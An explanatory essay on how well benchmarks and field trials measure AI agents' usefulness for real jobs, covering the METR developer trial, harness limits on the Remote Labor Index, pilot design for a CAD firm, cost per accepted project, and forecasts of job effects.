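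The closest model is a trial of AI coding tools that the evaluation nonprofit METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced software developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Coding agents have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is out of date, but the developers' mistake is still a good reason to measure time and quality instead of asking people whether a tool helps.

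A CAD firm could copy the design by randomly deciding, for each new job, whether the engineer may use the agent. The firm would record the hours until a senior engineer releases the drawing, and later count the corrections. If job times typically vary by a factor of two either way, the firm would need about 150 jobs in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 20% time saving. That is a few months of paid work for a medium-sized office.

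### Too low for the tasks, too high for the job

There are good reasons to think benchmark scores understate what agents can do. Brand and Burnham suspect that weak harnesses lowered agents' scores on several work benchmarks. On the Remote Labor Index, agents worked on Linux, where Photoshop and the CAD program Fusion 360 don't run, so they had to use GIMP and FreeCAD. CutVerse lets agents use only the mouse and keyboard, while a firm would let them write scripts. Checkers also reject some good work. Unlike employees, most agents in benchmarks can't ask a colleague when a brief is unclear.

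A simulated colleague doesn't fully solve the problem. Caban cites an experiment in which agents helped either real or simulated people with shopping tasks. Tests with simulated users underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Changing only the simulator shifted success rates by up to nine points.

One argument that scores overstate agents' competence is that benchmark designers supply clean and complete files. When Artificial Analysis made agents sort through thousands of messy files in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models towards a benchmark, much as schools teach to an exam.

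Benchmark designers also prefer tasks whose results they can check automatically, and developers can train models more easily on these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended work to its tests in November and found agents weaker there than at coding. METR's researchers asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful. Choosing what to simulate, or what a label should look like, is probably closer to designing evaluations than to coding.

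Both cases can be right, because old harnesses and strict checkers lower the score on the benchmark's tasks, while missing tasks make the score a poor guide to the rest of the job. Suppose an agent passes 40% of CAD tasks and would pass 60% with a better harness. The junior designers at Rolls-Royce spent about 17% of their time on CAD. If the tasks represented that work well, the better harness would raise the share of their week that the agent could handle from about 7% to 10%, but the score would still not measure how well it could do the other 83%.

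### What each decision needs

Comparing two models requires the least evidence. If both ran the same tasks in equally good harnesses, and the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce, the benchmark can show which is better at that kind of task. Errors in their scores matter little if they affect both models equally. The results for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 suggest that the tasks should be close to the intended work. A studio should therefore give more weight to the Remote Labor Index, and a simulation team to something like EngiWorld.

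A firm that is buying a tool also needs the level, the cost and some idea of which jobs will go wrong. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project on the Remote Labor Index. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable project would have cost

$150 / 0.158 ≈ $950

compared with an average of $600 for the freelancer. Most projects stayed under the limit, so the true figure is lower, but it doesn't include the time someone would spend picking out the one good result in six. A firm could do much better if it knew in advance which projects the agent handles well. Prunty and colleagues argue for this reason that a weaker system with predictable failures can be more useful than a stronger one that fails at random.

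One proposal is to score AI systems on 18 basic capabilities, such as memory and spatial understanding, and ask the people who do a job how much each one matters. Its proponents collected ratings from 410 employees in six fields. Comparing the scores with the ratings can produce a shortlist of tools to try, but they say it doesn't replace a pilot, just as an aptitude test doesn't replace a probationary period.

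Forecasting the effect on jobs is harder still, because it requires knowing what share of the work agents can do and how fast that share is growing. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, on over 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET. They found that AI mostly improves steadily across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. All the tasks were text-based, however, so the result may not carry over to CAD or retouching. Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks largely leave out interpersonal work, which is part of most jobs, so a forecast based on them would miss much of the work people would still do.

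A biased benchmark can also get the trend wrong, because its error cancels out between years only if it stays constant. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly six times as good as the four earlier agents, going by the automated judge's pass rates and the human baseline the judge was tuned to. According to the human evaluators, it was two and a half times as good.
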